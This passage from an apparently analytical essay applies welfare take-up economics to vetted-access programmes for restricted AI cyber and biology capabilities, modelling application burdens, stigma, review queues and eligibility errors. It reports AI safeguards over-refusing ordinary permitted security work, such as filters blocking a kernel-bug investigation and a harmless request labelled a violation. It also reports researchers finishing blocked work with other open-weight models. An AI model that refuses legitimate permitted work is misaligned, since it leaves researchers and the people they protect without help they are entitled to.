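Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) gave a classic version of that argument in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit, another would gain 10, and the agency cannot tell them apart. If applying takes 11 units of wellbeing from each applicant, the second person stays away, while the first applies and still gains 89 overall. The agency can then spend the money it saves on larger payments to people like the first. The 11 units are wasted, but Nichols and Zeckhauser think the sorting can be worth that loss.

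An ordeal sorts people better if it is a lighter burden on those who need the benefit more. One example is a rule that public insurance covers medical bills only for patients in hospital. Most seriously ill people would choose the hospital anyway, but someone with a minor complaint would rather stay at home. The rule can still hurt a person who needs care. Medicaid would cover a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home, and she got an exception only after President Reagan intervened.

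Ko and Moffitt point out that the argument can fail if needier people find applying harder or know less about the programme. A well-paid person loses more earnings by queuing for an hour, but someone who reads badly needs more effort to complete a difficult form. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can give the opposite result if the burden of applying is mental effort instead of time.

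### Stricter tests lose eligible people in two ways

Many burdens come from checking whether people qualify. Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, model this case and distinguish three errors:

- An eligible person does not apply.
- An eligible person applies and the agency rejects them.
- An ineligible person applies and the agency approves them.

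The first two are wrongful exclusions and the third is a wrongful grant.

In their model, *a* is the trait that decides whether someone should get the benefit, such as the ability to earn. For AI access, it could be the risk of trusting a person with the model. The developer wants to approve everyone whose *a* is below some limit, but it sees only an estimate:

*ã* = *a* + *ε*/*α*

Here *ε* is random error and *α* is the rigour of the test. Extra interviews or documents raise *α* and shrink the error, but they also raise *f*(*α*), the cost to the applicant. If access is worth *B* and the chance of approval is *P*, the earlier condition for applying simplifies to

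*P* × *B* > *f*(*α*)

If the limit separates the two groups correctly, a stricter test raises *P* for eligible people and lowers it for ineligible ones, but it is more burdensome for everyone. The error is also larger for people who are hard to assess, for instance because of a language barrier or because they don't know the procedures. Among eligible people, these are the least likely to apply.

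The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Access saves 40 hours of work, a short check takes the applicant 10 hours, and a thorough check takes 30.

| Applicant | Chance of approval, short check | Expected gain | Chance of approval, thorough check | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, easy to verify | 98% | 29 hours | Nearly 100% | 10 hours |
| Eligible, hard to verify | 60% | 14 hours | 69% | −2 hours |
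| Ineligible, hard to verify | 40% | 6 hours | 31% | −18 hours |

With the short check, all three kinds of people apply. The developer wrongly rejects 40 percent of the hard-to-verify researchers and wrongly approves 40 percent of the ineligible applicants. With the thorough check, the ineligible people don't apply, but neither do the hard-to-verify researchers, even though the developer would be more likely to approve these researchers than under the short check.

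Kleven and Kopczuk prove that an agency can always design a programme that makes no wrongful grants. But the best such programme still deters some eligible people from applying and rejects others, unless its budget is small. Real programmes make all three errors, sometimes often. Kleven and Kopczuk cite a study of US disability benefits that put the rate of wrongful awards at about 20 percent and wrongful rejections at about 60 percent.

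A wrongful welfare payment uses up money that could have gone to someone else, whereas a wrongful grant of cyber access could harm people outside the programme. An AI developer therefore has reason to accept more wrongful exclusions than a benefit agency would. A stricter check is worthwhile if

*G* × *H* > *E* × *V* + *T*

where *G* is the number of wrongful grants it prevents, *H* is the harm from each, *E* is the number of eligible people it loses, *V* is what access is worth to each of them and to those they protect, and *T* is the extra time that the remaining applicants spend.

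Suppose a stricter check prevents one wrongful grant a year. It also keeps out 200 researchers, whose access would have been worth 15 hours each, and adds five hours for each of the 400 who still apply. The total loss is 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 hours, so the check is worthwhile only if the attacker would have done more damage than 5,000 hours of skilled work could make up for. A serious intrusion could easily do that. But *H* should include only the damage beyond what the attacker could have done with an open-weight model, which may be much less than the total damage.

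### Who gave up in Indonesia and the United States

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Targeting*, tested whether making people apply improves targeting. They worked in 400 Indonesian villages where the government was introducing a cash benefit for very poor families. In half the villages, officials drew up a list of households, interviewed them at home and automatically enrolled those who passed a test based on about 30 questions, mostly about housing and possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the test.

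Recipients in the villages that required an application were poorer, consuming 21 percent less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest households were twice as likely to get the benefit in those villages. Even so, only about 60 percent of the very poor applied.

The average household would have spent about $1.70 in time and travel to apply for a benefit of about $130 a year for six years. Even this small cost could deter better-off households because they expected to fail the eligibility test. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6 percent chance of passing. When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site farther away, fewer people applied, but targeting did not improve.

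Meetings before registration also helped the villagers judge their chances. Facilitators stressed that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. AI developers might help applicants in a similar way by explaining clearly who qualifies, which would discourage people with no chance from applying without putting off those with a good chance.

Deshpande and Li found the opposite pattern in the United States. They studied 118 closures of Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide who is medically eligible. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later. Applications fell by 10 percent and the number of recipients by 16 percent, so the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have received benefits.

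| Severity of the condition | How Deshpande and Li defined it | Fall in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Never approved | 5% |
| Medium | Rejected at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| High | Approved at first, might improve | 17% |
| Very high | Approved at first, not expected to improve | 3% |

The people with medium severity were eligible, but the first examiner had not recognised that they were. They resemble the hard-to-verify people in Kleven and Kopczuk's model, who are the first eligible people to give up when applying becomes harder. This seems the most relevant result for AI access, because a researcher can be skilled and honest without being able to prove it quickly.

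Applications also fell more among people who had not finished high school (14 percent) than among college graduates (5 percent). This difference probably carries over less well to restricted AI access, since most security researchers and biologists are used to complicated forms.

The Pennsylvania experiment with food assistance gave mixed evidence. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that people who enrolled because of a letter or help with the form qualified for smaller benefits and were less sick than people who enrolled without either. The burdens had apparently kept out less needy people, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. But the 70 percent who never called in response to a letter looked needier than those who did. Similarly, the researchers who respond to a developer's reminder may not be the ones with the most to gain.

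The type of application may explain part of the difference between Indonesia and the disability programme. Indonesian applicants were interviewed about their possessions and did not have to build a case. Disability applicants have to give details of their treatment, medication and work history, and the offices that closed had helped them do this. Applications for AI access are more like the disability forms, because applicants describe their work and, for higher tiers, collect evidence of it.

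### Low use is partly the aim

Developers want some people to stay away. The users whom the safeguards block and who lack vetted access include malicious users, honest researchers who would gain little from access, and honest researchers who would gain a lot but have weak credentials. The table compares two hypothetical programmes, each with 1,000 blocked users.

| Blocked users | Programme A | Programme B |
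|---|---|---|
| Obtained access | 200 | 200 |
| Malicious, no access | 500 | 100 |
| Honest with little to gain, no access | 250 | 200 |
| Honest with much to gain but weak credentials, no access | 50 | 500 |

In both programmes, 20 percent of blocked users obtained access. Programme A works roughly as its developer intended, while Programme B excludes 500 people whom it could have helped a lot. A proper take-up rate would leave out malicious users, who are not eligible, and would be 40 percent for A and 22 percent for B. Even 40 percent looks low compared with many welfare programmes, but most of A's honest non-users lose very little, so a low rate alone cannot show that vetting has failed.

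The two groups of honest non-users also need different remedies. A shorter form would attract people with little to gain from access, but researchers with weak credentials would benefit more from other ways to prove they are trustworthy.

### Early-career bug hunters

Reviewers arguably favour people with a public record, which can disadvantage bug hunters at the start of their careers. Anthropic tells applicants that links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries and certification directories, speed up a review. It wants any linked bug bounty profile to be publicly visible, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Someone who has reported flaws only to companies that keep the reports private may have little to link to.

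The current rules for Defense Access, the lowest tier, largely resolve the complaint. Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters among the individuals who can apply, and it requires no minimum experience or publications. Rejected applicants can reapply with stronger evidence after seven days.

The complaint is more convincing for Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. A beginner can still get access through an employer, which names its testing team in the application and can later add people from that team if they meet the security requirements. An in-house team does not have to show published work, so its members do not need public reputations.

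Two friends who start a firm just after passing their exams would have to wait until it was a year old to qualify under the route for small testing firms without a recognised credential. A certified tester who works alone could never qualify under this route. A recent public credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability would exempt them from these conditions.

Anthropic has good reason to ask small firms without a credential for more evidence, because it knows less about them and is more likely to misjudge them. But the firms that are hardest to verify then have to do the most to apply, and Kleven and Kopczuk's model predicts that some eligible ones will give up.

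Anthropic could check how often it wrongly rejects eligible researchers by counting the applicants it rejects at first and later approves. These applicants are the nearest equivalent to the disability applicants who won on appeal. If many of them are early in their careers, other early-career researchers have probably given up after a first rejection or never applied.

### Academics, small organisations and researchers outside the United States

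Anthropic's rules give no breakdown of applicants or rejections, but they suggest where some groups might have trouble.

Universities apply as organisations. For Red Team Access, Anthropic describes the evidence it wants from in-house testing teams, testing firms and government teams, but has no separate description for university laboratories that study attacks. A university with its own testing team could apply as an in-house team. A laboratory would fit that route less well, because it may not test the university's systems. Its students also change every year, and Anthropic lets an organisation add only members of the team named in its application.

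A small organisation on a Team plan has to switch to an Enterprise or API account before it can apply for Red Team Access. It also spreads the fixed cost of the security requirements over fewer users, so these requirements, like the application itself, give a small team more reason to give up than a large one.

Researchers outside the United States can verify their identity with a passport or national identity card. The evidence required for Red Team Access is less equally available across countries. Anthropic accepts some international credentials, such as an ISO security certificate or membership of the international forum of incident-response teams. Its examples of testing accreditations include CHECK, a British government scheme, and an American one for assessors of cloud services. A firm elsewhere may hold an equally demanding national accreditation that reviewers don't recognise or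 cannot read about in English. Anthropic may accept accreditations beyond its examples, but the firm cannot be sure before it applies.

Nationality could matter most for Specialized Access, because the US government takes part in every review. A company that tests a power grid outside the US would have to describe that work in a review involving a foreign government. Some well-qualified companies might refuse, or their own governments might object.

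The biology programmes also treat countries differently. GPT-Rosalind's route for principal investigators covers only US universities, so a small laboratory abroad could have more trouble getting access than an equally good American one, even if OpenAI would trust both.

### Attackers and busy scientists

For Nichols and Zeckhauser, a restriction is useful only if it burdens impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. Long forms probably fail this test, because they take an attacker about as many hours as a scientist, and the attacker may gain much more by finishing them. In the earlier example, the thorough check deterred ineligible people who valued access at 40 hours. But an attacker who valued access at 100 hours would apply, because the expected gain would be 0.31 × 100 − 30 = 1 hour, while the hard-to-verify researcher would still stay away.

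Identity checks and data retention come closer to meeting the condition. An honest researcher who provides a passport and lets the developer keep records of their work gives up some privacy, while a criminal risks arrest. Some honest people mind, including the software engineer who objected to Anthropic's identity check, but the difference in burden between honest people and criminals is much larger than for a time-consuming form.

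People with a legitimate claim to disability benefits give up easily. Deshpande and Li estimate that those on the margin of applying behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, even though many had earned very little. A scientist with a grant deadline might be just as easy to put off. The studies are less informative about attackers. The better-off Indonesians who did not apply were not determined to get the money, so they are more like a curious user who might misuse the model than like a professional criminal. A short application and a credible check may be enough to put off the curious user, but the accuracy of the check probably matters far more than the length of the form in stopping the criminal.

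The Indonesian experiment varied the distance to the registration site, and a developer could run a similar test of whether its paperwork screens out people who would misuse access. It would randomly give some applicants a longer form, use the same identity check and approval standard for everyone, and compare how many people in each group finished and how many approved users later misused their access. If the longer form reduced applications but not the rate of misuse, the extra questions would be keeping out researchers without improving safety. Misuse should be rare among approved users, and the developer would detect only some of it, so the test would need a large programme or several years of data.

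## Stigma, prestige and distrust

Even when claiming a benefit takes little time or money, people may be reluctant to do it because they feel ashamed of needing help or expect officials to treat them badly. Security researchers have little reason to feel ashamed of passing a developer's checks, and some of their employers announce it in press releases. But some researchers resent having to ask for access, or do not want the developer to see their work.

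### How stigma enters the model

In 1983 Robert Moffitt, who later wrote the survey of take-up with Ko, published a model that explained why people turn down money they could have. In simplified form, someone with other income *Y* claims a benefit *B* only if

*U*(*Y* + *γB*) − *φ* > *U*(*Y*)

Here *φ* is the loss of utility from being on welfare, which is the same however large the benefit is. The fraction *γ* makes a dollar of welfare worth less than a dollar of wages, so the loss it represents grows with the benefit.

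If stigma is a flat cost, so that being on welfare feels as bad as losing $40 a week, a person refuses a benefit of $30 but accepts one of $60. If stigma instead makes each welfare dollar feel like 70 cents, $30 still feels like a gain of $21, so the person claims. Only the flat cost can explain why more people claim when benefits rise. Moffitt tested for both costs in data on single women and found evidence only of the flat one (Manchester and Mumford, *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?*, 2011). The term *S* in the earlier condition for applying to an AI programme is also a flat cost.

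Economists can't observe *φ* directly, so they estimate it from the people who don't claim when the model predicts they would. The estimate therefore also includes any other deterrent the model leaves out. Moffitt recognised that his estimate included the effort of finding out about welfare. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, add that paperwork and errors in measuring eligibility can also be mistaken for stigma.

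Manchester and Mumford tried to separate the cost of shame from the cost of time by comparing women who used one US food programme with women who used two. They assumed that using a second programme takes more time but brings no further shame. On that assumption, the psychological cost averaged $118 a week, more than four times the time cost of both programmes together. But any other burden that people bear only once, such as learning how welfare offices work, would also count as shame. The ratio also differs between versions of *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?*, one of which says only that psychological costs are "at least as large" as time costs.

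Celhay and colleagues avoided the problem by studying whether people admit to receiving benefits. They matched survey answers in New York to official payment records and found that between a quarter and more than half of recipients did not report their benefits. Recipients hid them less often in neighbourhoods where more people received them, and this pattern was stronger in interviews than on forms returned by post. Paperwork cannot easily explain that, so this is good evidence that stigma exists. It does not show how many people give up a benefit because of stigma, since people can hide a benefit from an interviewer without losing the money.

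### Letters that tried to reduce shame

Experiments can test stigma more directly by changing the wording of a message. Lasky-Fink and Linos, in *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, tested two versions of a message about emergency rental assistance during the COVID-19 pandemic. One only gave information. The other added that needing help with rent was not the reader's fault and presented the programme as help that residents deserved.

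The city of Austin, Texas, emailed more than 50,000 residents. Of those sent the plain email, 2.0 percent clicked through to the application site, compared with 2.7 percent of those sent the destigmatising one. The city could not tell how many of those who clicked went on to apply. The experiment in Denver measured applications from about 62,500 households that probably rented their homes, some of which received no postcard. *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, 2023) reports the results after eight weeks.

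| Group in Denver | Asked for an application form | Submitted an application |
|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.9% | 0.53% |
| Information only | 1.4% | 0.66% |
| Information and destigmatising wording | 1.6% | 0.73% |

The first column of results covers only the 25,229 households served by the largest of the three nonprofits that ran the programme, because the other two did not keep systematic records of requests.

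The destigmatising postcard raised applications by 38 percent over no postcard and by 11 percent over the plain one, so most of the 38 percent came from telling people about the programme. The 11 percent difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a fall of about a tenth to a rise of about a third. *Research finds that getting low-income people the help they need*, a popular article by Lasky-Fink and Linos (2024), gives nearly the same figures (37 and 11 percent) but does not mention that the 11 percent was not significant.

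Similar wording, meant to reduce the psychological burden of applying, had no effect in a much larger trial with about 276,000 Californian students who probably qualified for food assistance. A simpler message raised applications by 7 percent, and sending a postcard as well as an email nearly doubled applications. Bhargava and Manoli also found that letters meant to reduce stigma did not meaningfully raise claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, though that credit carries less stigma than most benefits.

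These results favour Currie's view that concrete transaction costs usually matter more than stigma. In Pennsylvania, help with the form nearly doubled the share of callers who applied, and no change of wording has had nearly as large an effect. But this comparison may somewhat understate the role of stigma, because a nonprofit can take over most of the paperwork, whereas a postcard can remove only a small part of the shame that somebody has felt for years. The trials show that wording is a weak remedy for stigma, but not how much stigma reduces take-up.

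### Four kinds of stigma

Lasky Fink et al. argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. They built a four-part scale from 49 survey questions and then used it in surveys of US adults. The last column of the table is a conjecture about what each part would mean for a security researcher.

| Part of the scale | What it measures | Possible equivalent in AI access |
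|---|---|---|
| Societal | Negative beliefs about recipients, such as that they waste money | Believing that people who want exploit code are up to no good |
| Internalised | Shame at being a recipient | Feeling less skilled for relying on AI |
| General anticipated | Expecting others to look down on recipients | Expecting colleagues to disapprove of handing over an ID |
| Anticipated treatment | Expecting unfair or disrespectful treatment when applying | Expecting the developer to treat applicants as suspects |

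Among low-income respondents, those who scored one standard deviation higher on internalised stigma were 18.8 percentage points less likely to say they would apply for a benefit. The difference was 12.3 points for societal stigma and smaller for the two kinds of anticipated stigma. These are correlations with what people say they would do, and as in the Hong Kong survey, the decision not to claim may have come before the stigma.

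Among means-tested programmes, cash welfare and rental assistance carried the most stigma and Medicaid the least, though all carried more than Social Security, which is not means-tested. In a further experiment, 4,000 people compared pairs of invented programmes. Programmes limited to families earning up to $10,000 scored about 4 to 5 percentage points higher on every part of the stigma scale than those with a limit of $58,000. Strict requirements made conservatives 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed to join a programme, and liberals 3.2 points more likely.

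The result for income limits is a reason to doubt that ordinary welfare stigma carries over to AI access. People can infer that someone who receives a means-tested benefit is poor, and the stricter the test, the poorer the recipient must be. Passing a developer's checks is a sign that somebody examined a researcher's credentials and found them good enough, so stricter checks make approval look better.

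### Approval as a badge

Several companies have announced their acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Zafran (2026), a security company, wrote in a June blog post that its acceptance was a step toward a lasting advantage for defenders. Driven Tech, which sells managed IT services, said in a July press release that it had been "selected". Cycode's announcement quoted its chief technology officer. Zafran told customers that they would never use the restricted access themselves, so its post was presumably meant to raise their opinion of the company.

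These announcements show that some vendors are proud of being approved, or expect it to impress customers. They are not evidence of how often the vendors use the model or why they applied. They also come from a selected group, because a company that Anthropic rejected, or that found the process embarrassing, would be unlikely to issue a press release.

If approval is valuable as a label, stigma has the opposite sign in the condition for applying. Let *K* be the value of being able to advertise approval, measured in hours of work like the other terms. Like the price of access, it belongs inside the brackets:

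*p* × (*R* − *O* + *K*) > *L* + *A*

Suppose a vendor would save no time with the restricted model, so *R* − *O* is zero, but values the label at 20 hours, so *K* is 20. With a 70 percent chance of approval, its expected gain is 14 hours. The application takes 12, so the vendor applies, though it may never use the access. For an open-source maintainer with no customers to impress, *K* is about zero, and the same application is worthwhile only if the model would save at least 17 hours.

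A programme with many such vendors would have plenty of applications and approvals but few active users, and its approval figures would overstate its value to defence. The vendors would also take up reviewers' time. Nobody outside the developers can tell whether a programme has this problem. A developer could find out by comparing usage at companies that announced their approval with usage at similar companies that did not. A better test would be to offer an official badge to a random half of the companies it invites to apply. If the badge raised applications but not regular use, the additional applicants would be applying for the badge rather than to use the capabilities.

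Prestige would also change differently from stigma as participation grows. Celhay and colleagues found less stigma where more neighbours received benefits, which suggests that take-up can encourage further take-up. A label, however, loses value as more competitors hold it, so the vendors that join early may be a poor guide to those that join later. If every competitor held the label, though, customers could start to demand it.

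Stigma can affect businesses too, however. Lasky-Fink surveyed landlords in Minneapolis about a programme that helps poor tenants pay rent, and received 1,088 responses. Their view of tenants with vouchers seemed to deter landlords more than inspections and other logistical problems did. An institution could likewise avoid an AI programme because of what joining would imply about its work. A university might be happy to announce a grant for drug discovery but uneasy about announcing that it needs a model with fewer biological safeguards. This is conjecture, but it would explain low take-up at institutions where nobody is personally ashamed.

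### Objecting to the developer as judge

The expectation of unfair or disrespectful treatment is the part of the stigma scale that fits researchers best, and some researchers have described such treatment. Antipov (2026), in *«Унизительно»*, reported that OpenAI's filters interfered with a researcher's investigation of a Linux kernel bug. The researcher called the experience humiliating and finished the work with Chinese models.

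The software engineer who writes as ./techtipsy objected to the waiting time and the ID check, and also thought it absurd to need a company's approval to protect a service they ran themselves. The engineer pointed out that criminals use models that have no safeguards, without asking for approval, and suggested that Anthropic might want regulation that would keep out competitors. The engineer eventually confirmed and fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU.

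A shorter form would not satisfy someone with these objections. An independent body that vetted researchers for every developer might, because the company selling the model would no longer decide whose work was legitimate. But that body would still ask for an ID, which the engineer also disliked.

It is hard to say how common this attitude is. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the engineer's post received more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News. That shows interest in the subject, but readers vote for many reasons and most probably do not do security work. The head of the security company RemoteThreat, quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), said that such policies push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open-weight models. He may be right, but he did not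 say how many specialists have switched.

Other researchers accept the arrangement. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes how the safeguards interrupted his work in Claude Code. He reports security flaws to the operators of exposed systems in his own time, and he thought it absolutely right that such capabilities were not open to everyone. He applied from his private account, showed his ID, and gave his blog and public profiles as evidence. He and the engineer faced the same kind of block and much the same requirements, so their different decisions probably owe a good deal to their views on vetting.

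### Having sensitive work logged

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. Anthropic's data-retention rule is part of what they accept, and it is a serious drawback for some work. The technical director of Crowdfense, a company that deals in undisclosed software flaws, told InternetUA that it uses hosted models mainly for reverse engineering. It looks for flaws and writes exploits on its own systems so that the material never leaves them. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and criminals could use it if it leaked.

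This doesn't require any distrust of the developer's motives. Suppose a flaw is worth $500,000 while it stays secret, and storing a record of it on someone else's servers adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. The expected loss is $500 per flaw. A researcher who would save 15 hours a year, worth $100 each, gains $1,500, so three such flaws a year would cancel the gain. Someone who reviews old code for known mistakes loses almost nothing by having that work logged.

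Logging therefore tends to deter the people with the most valuable secrets. This is worse for defence than deterring people at random if they would report what they find, but their absence may be no loss if they would sell it to an attacker. Vetting is also an extra deterrent only to the extent that it adds risk, and a researcher who sends code to a hosted model under ordinary terms has already accepted much of the risk.

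### Fear of being flagged

A researcher might also worry that applying, or typing the wrong request, will put them on a list of suspects, but this is mostly conjecture. The engineer feared a leaked passport and a rejection, and van de Meer reported no such worry. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since November 12, 2026, permits research on systems the user owns or operates, and KIberblick notes that under the policy a block is not in itself a violation. But the message Helton saw in April described a harmless request as an apparent violation.

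The law could make the worry more reasonable. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, warns that ten US state bills could discourage AI-assisted security work. The bills regulate developers, but none protects researchers who use the models in good faith. One bill, in Michigan, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A cautious developer might respond by blocking or reporting more borderline requests. Disclose.io is arguing from incentives and does not show that any researcher has avoided the models.

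Benefit claimants have a related but better-founded fear of being wrongly accused of fraud and made to repay money. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, often money they had already spent. A family that knows about such cases can reasonably decide not to claim a benefit it is entitled to. A security researcher wrongly accused of misuse would usually lose access and perhaps an account, which is serious in the middle of a project but would not leave the researcher in debt. The nearest equivalent to a repayment demand is the liability clause in OpenAI's biology terms.

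In the surveys by Lasky Fink et al., people with less trust in government expected worse treatment, and people who expected worse treatment were less willing to apply. But internalised shame accounted for about two-thirds of the explained variation in willingness in one statistical model, while expected treatment accounted for under a third in another. If benefits are any guide, expecting bad treatment is the kind of stigma most likely to carry over to AI access, but one of the weaker kinds. Researchers can act on it more easily than poor families can, though, because they can download another model, while families have no other welfare office to apply to.

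A developer could measure the fear of being flagged by changing one sentence in its block message for half of blocked users. The new sentence would say that a block is not an accusation and does not count against an application, provided this is true. The Denver postcard suggests the effect would be small. If applications rose much more than that, fear would be a larger obstacle than the public complaints suggest.

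All the complaints described here come from people in software and security, so they are weak evidence about biologists. Many biologists are used to having committees approve their experiments, so they may resent a developer's review less. But they may worry more about logging, because an unpublished result or a patentable compound loses value if a rival sees it first.

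## Refusals, waiting and loss of access

Researchers who finish an application for restricted AI capabilities may still not get access, or may lose it later. Benefit offices also reject people, keep them waiting and stop payments, but the law usually leaves them less choice than a company has. Low use of an AI programme can therefore result from the developer's decision to let in only a few people, which is a rare cause of low take-up in food assistance.

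### Entitlements and discretionary access

With an entitlement such as US food assistance, the government must pay everyone who qualifies and applies, however many people that is. Families can appeal a refusal, and since the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, states have had to offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments.

Access to restricted AI capabilities is discretionary, and Anthropic does not guarantee approval even to applicants who have the evidence it asks for. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region and turns down individuals under 18, so some people cannot be approved however good their work is.

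Take-up can also be low because the developer lacks the capacity to accept more users. Suppose 1,000 security teams are eligible, 400 apply, and the developer has enough staff to approve 200. Take-up is 20 percent. A shorter form might bring in another 200 applications, but take-up would stay at 20 percent and the queue would grow. Hiring more reviewers could raise take-up to 40 percent without any change to the form. Most of the experiments with letters and help took place in benefit programmes without such a limit, so their results apply only where the developer can accept more users.

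### Invitations and seat limits

Developers have often restricted supply by choosing who gets a new model first. When OpenAI started its cyber pilot in February 2026, people could verify their identity on a website. But researchers who needed more permissive models could only "express interest" in an invitation-only programme, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a handpicked group. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to release a new model that way.

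OpenAI presented its own April release as more open. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But the rollout was gradual, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected onboarding to take time. In September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the full power of OpenAI's next model. An organisation in Daybreak Red still needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A researcher whom the developer never invited has not declined anything, so counting that person as non-take-up would be a mistake.

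Anthropic also restricts supply by limiting each organisation to 75 Red Team users and 25 Specialized users. On its developer platform, every administrator of the organisation counts towards these limits. A firm with 15 administrators has room for 60 other people in the Red Team tier and only 10 in the Specialized tier. If the firm exceeds a limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within that limit. Small firms will rarely notice these limits. A consultancy with 300 penetration testers would count as one approved organisation even though most of its testers had no access.

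### How long reviews take

Anthropic publishes targets for its decisions:

| Application | Target |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | None |
| Permission to serve clients | About one week |

People who write exploits now wait longer for access than they did in the summer. At that time, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company had a single level of access, which covered exploitation, and aimed to answer applicants within two business days. Exploitation work now requires Red Team Access, which also gives approved teams the stronger Mythos models.

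Waiting lowers *R* − *O* because it shortens the period in which access is useful, even though it takes up none of a researcher's working time. A four-week wait removes about 4 percent of the saving for someone who needs the model for two years, but two-thirds of the saving for a tester whose contract lasts six weeks.

Even a two-day wait may be too long for a team under attack, so it would have to apply in advance, without knowing whether it will ever need access. If access would save 40 hours during an incident, and the chance of an incident in the next year is 20 percent, the expected saving is only 8 hours. Many teams would reasonably put off applying, then find during an attack that they should have applied.

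Mistakes on the form can also be slow to fix, because applicants cannot edit or cancel an application after submitting it. If a testing firm uploads the wrong document and Anthropic rejects the application after two weeks, the firm has to wait seven days to reapply and another two weeks for the second review. It waits five weeks in total instead of two, even if both reviews meet their target.

### What a queue shows

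Anthropic says Red Team reviews are delayed "because of high demand". The delay is evidence that applications have been arriving faster than reviewers can decide them, but it does not show how many there are. A new applicant would wait four weeks if 400 applications were waiting and reviewers decided 100 a week, or if 40 were waiting and they decided 10 a week.

The queue shows that the requirements have not put off every team that does offensive security work, but not what share of eligible teams have applied, how many applicants will qualify, or how many would use the access regularly. It may also understate demand, since some teams probably read about the delay and decided not to apply. Anthropic could answer several of these questions by publishing monthly counts of applications, approvals and rejections in each tier.

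### Mistaken refusals

In its summer rules, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It gave applicants an appeal form, which approved users could also submit if the safeguards still blocked legitimate work. The current rules mention reapplication but no appeal form.

An appeal would suit a researcher if the reviewer misread good evidence, because somebody would look at the same evidence again. Reapplying may or may not lead to a fresh judgement. If a researcher has a 60 percent chance of approval each time and the two decisions are independent, two attempts give an 84 percent chance. If the second reviewer would repeat the first one's mistake, the chance stays at 60 percent and reapplying wastes the researcher's time. This matters because the people whom the US disability programme first rejected and later approved on appeal were also the most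 likely to give up when applying became harder.

### Approval that people cannot use

US housing vouchers are the closest welfare parallel to a programme that limits supply and leaves some approved people without the benefit. The government funds a fixed number of vouchers, so eligible families often wait for years. A family that receives one must then find a private landlord who will accept it before it expires.

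Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak (2024) report in *Housing Voucher Lease-Up Rates* that nearly 40 percent of recipients fail to lease a home with their voucher. Their data cover about 85,000 new recipients a year at 433 metropolitan housing authorities from 2015 to 2019, according to *New Study on HCV Lease-Up Rates Finds Variation Across Race and Location* (2024), a summary by CLPHA, an association of large housing authorities. Roughly 34,000 families a year therefore fail to lease a home. They had waited two and a half years on average for the voucher, so few can have been indifferent to it.

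The housing market explains much of the failure. Families succeeded less often where few homes were vacant or the housing was older. Black and Hispanic renters searched for longer and succeeded less often. A later study by the same researchers, summarised by the housing advocacy coalition NLIHC (2025), found that success rates had fallen considerably as rental markets tightened. Ellen and colleagues suggest giving families more time, setting rent ceilings by neighbourhood, and enforcing laws that bar landlords from refusing vouchers, none of which would make the application easier.

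Agencies can spend nearly all their voucher money even when some families fail to use their vouchers, because they reissue unused vouchers to other families. *Agencies Generally Use All Available Voucher Funding to Help Families Afford Housing*, from the US policy research centre CBPP, therefore treats the share of funds in use and the share of families who succeed in using a voucher as separate measures. An AI programme needs the same distinction, because a developer's reviewers could be working at full capacity while many of the people they approve never use the model.

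The 40 percent figure does not forecast AI access, because voucher holders compete for a limited number of homes, whereas one approved researcher's use of a model does not usually prevent another's. But approved researchers can also fail to get what they applied for. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work in every tier. OpenAI says that under Daybreak a separate system may stop or reroute an approved researcher's request, or the model itself may decline to help.

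Some of these failures have simple causes, such as forgetting to turn on the Daybreak switch in Codex. A program that sends requests to one of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1 Terra, gets the standard safeguards unless each request includes the Daybreak setting. Requests that the safeguards block by mistake may be harder to resolve. OpenAI invites users to report these mistakes, but tells them not to send exploit targets or third parties' confidential data unless OpenAI asks for them. A tester may have to argue that a request was legitimate without including the details that would prove it.

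### Losing access while still eligible

Benefit recipients can lose their payments even when their need has not changed. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, measured this for food assistance in San Francisco, where more than half of active cases fail recertification. These families may have stopped qualifying.

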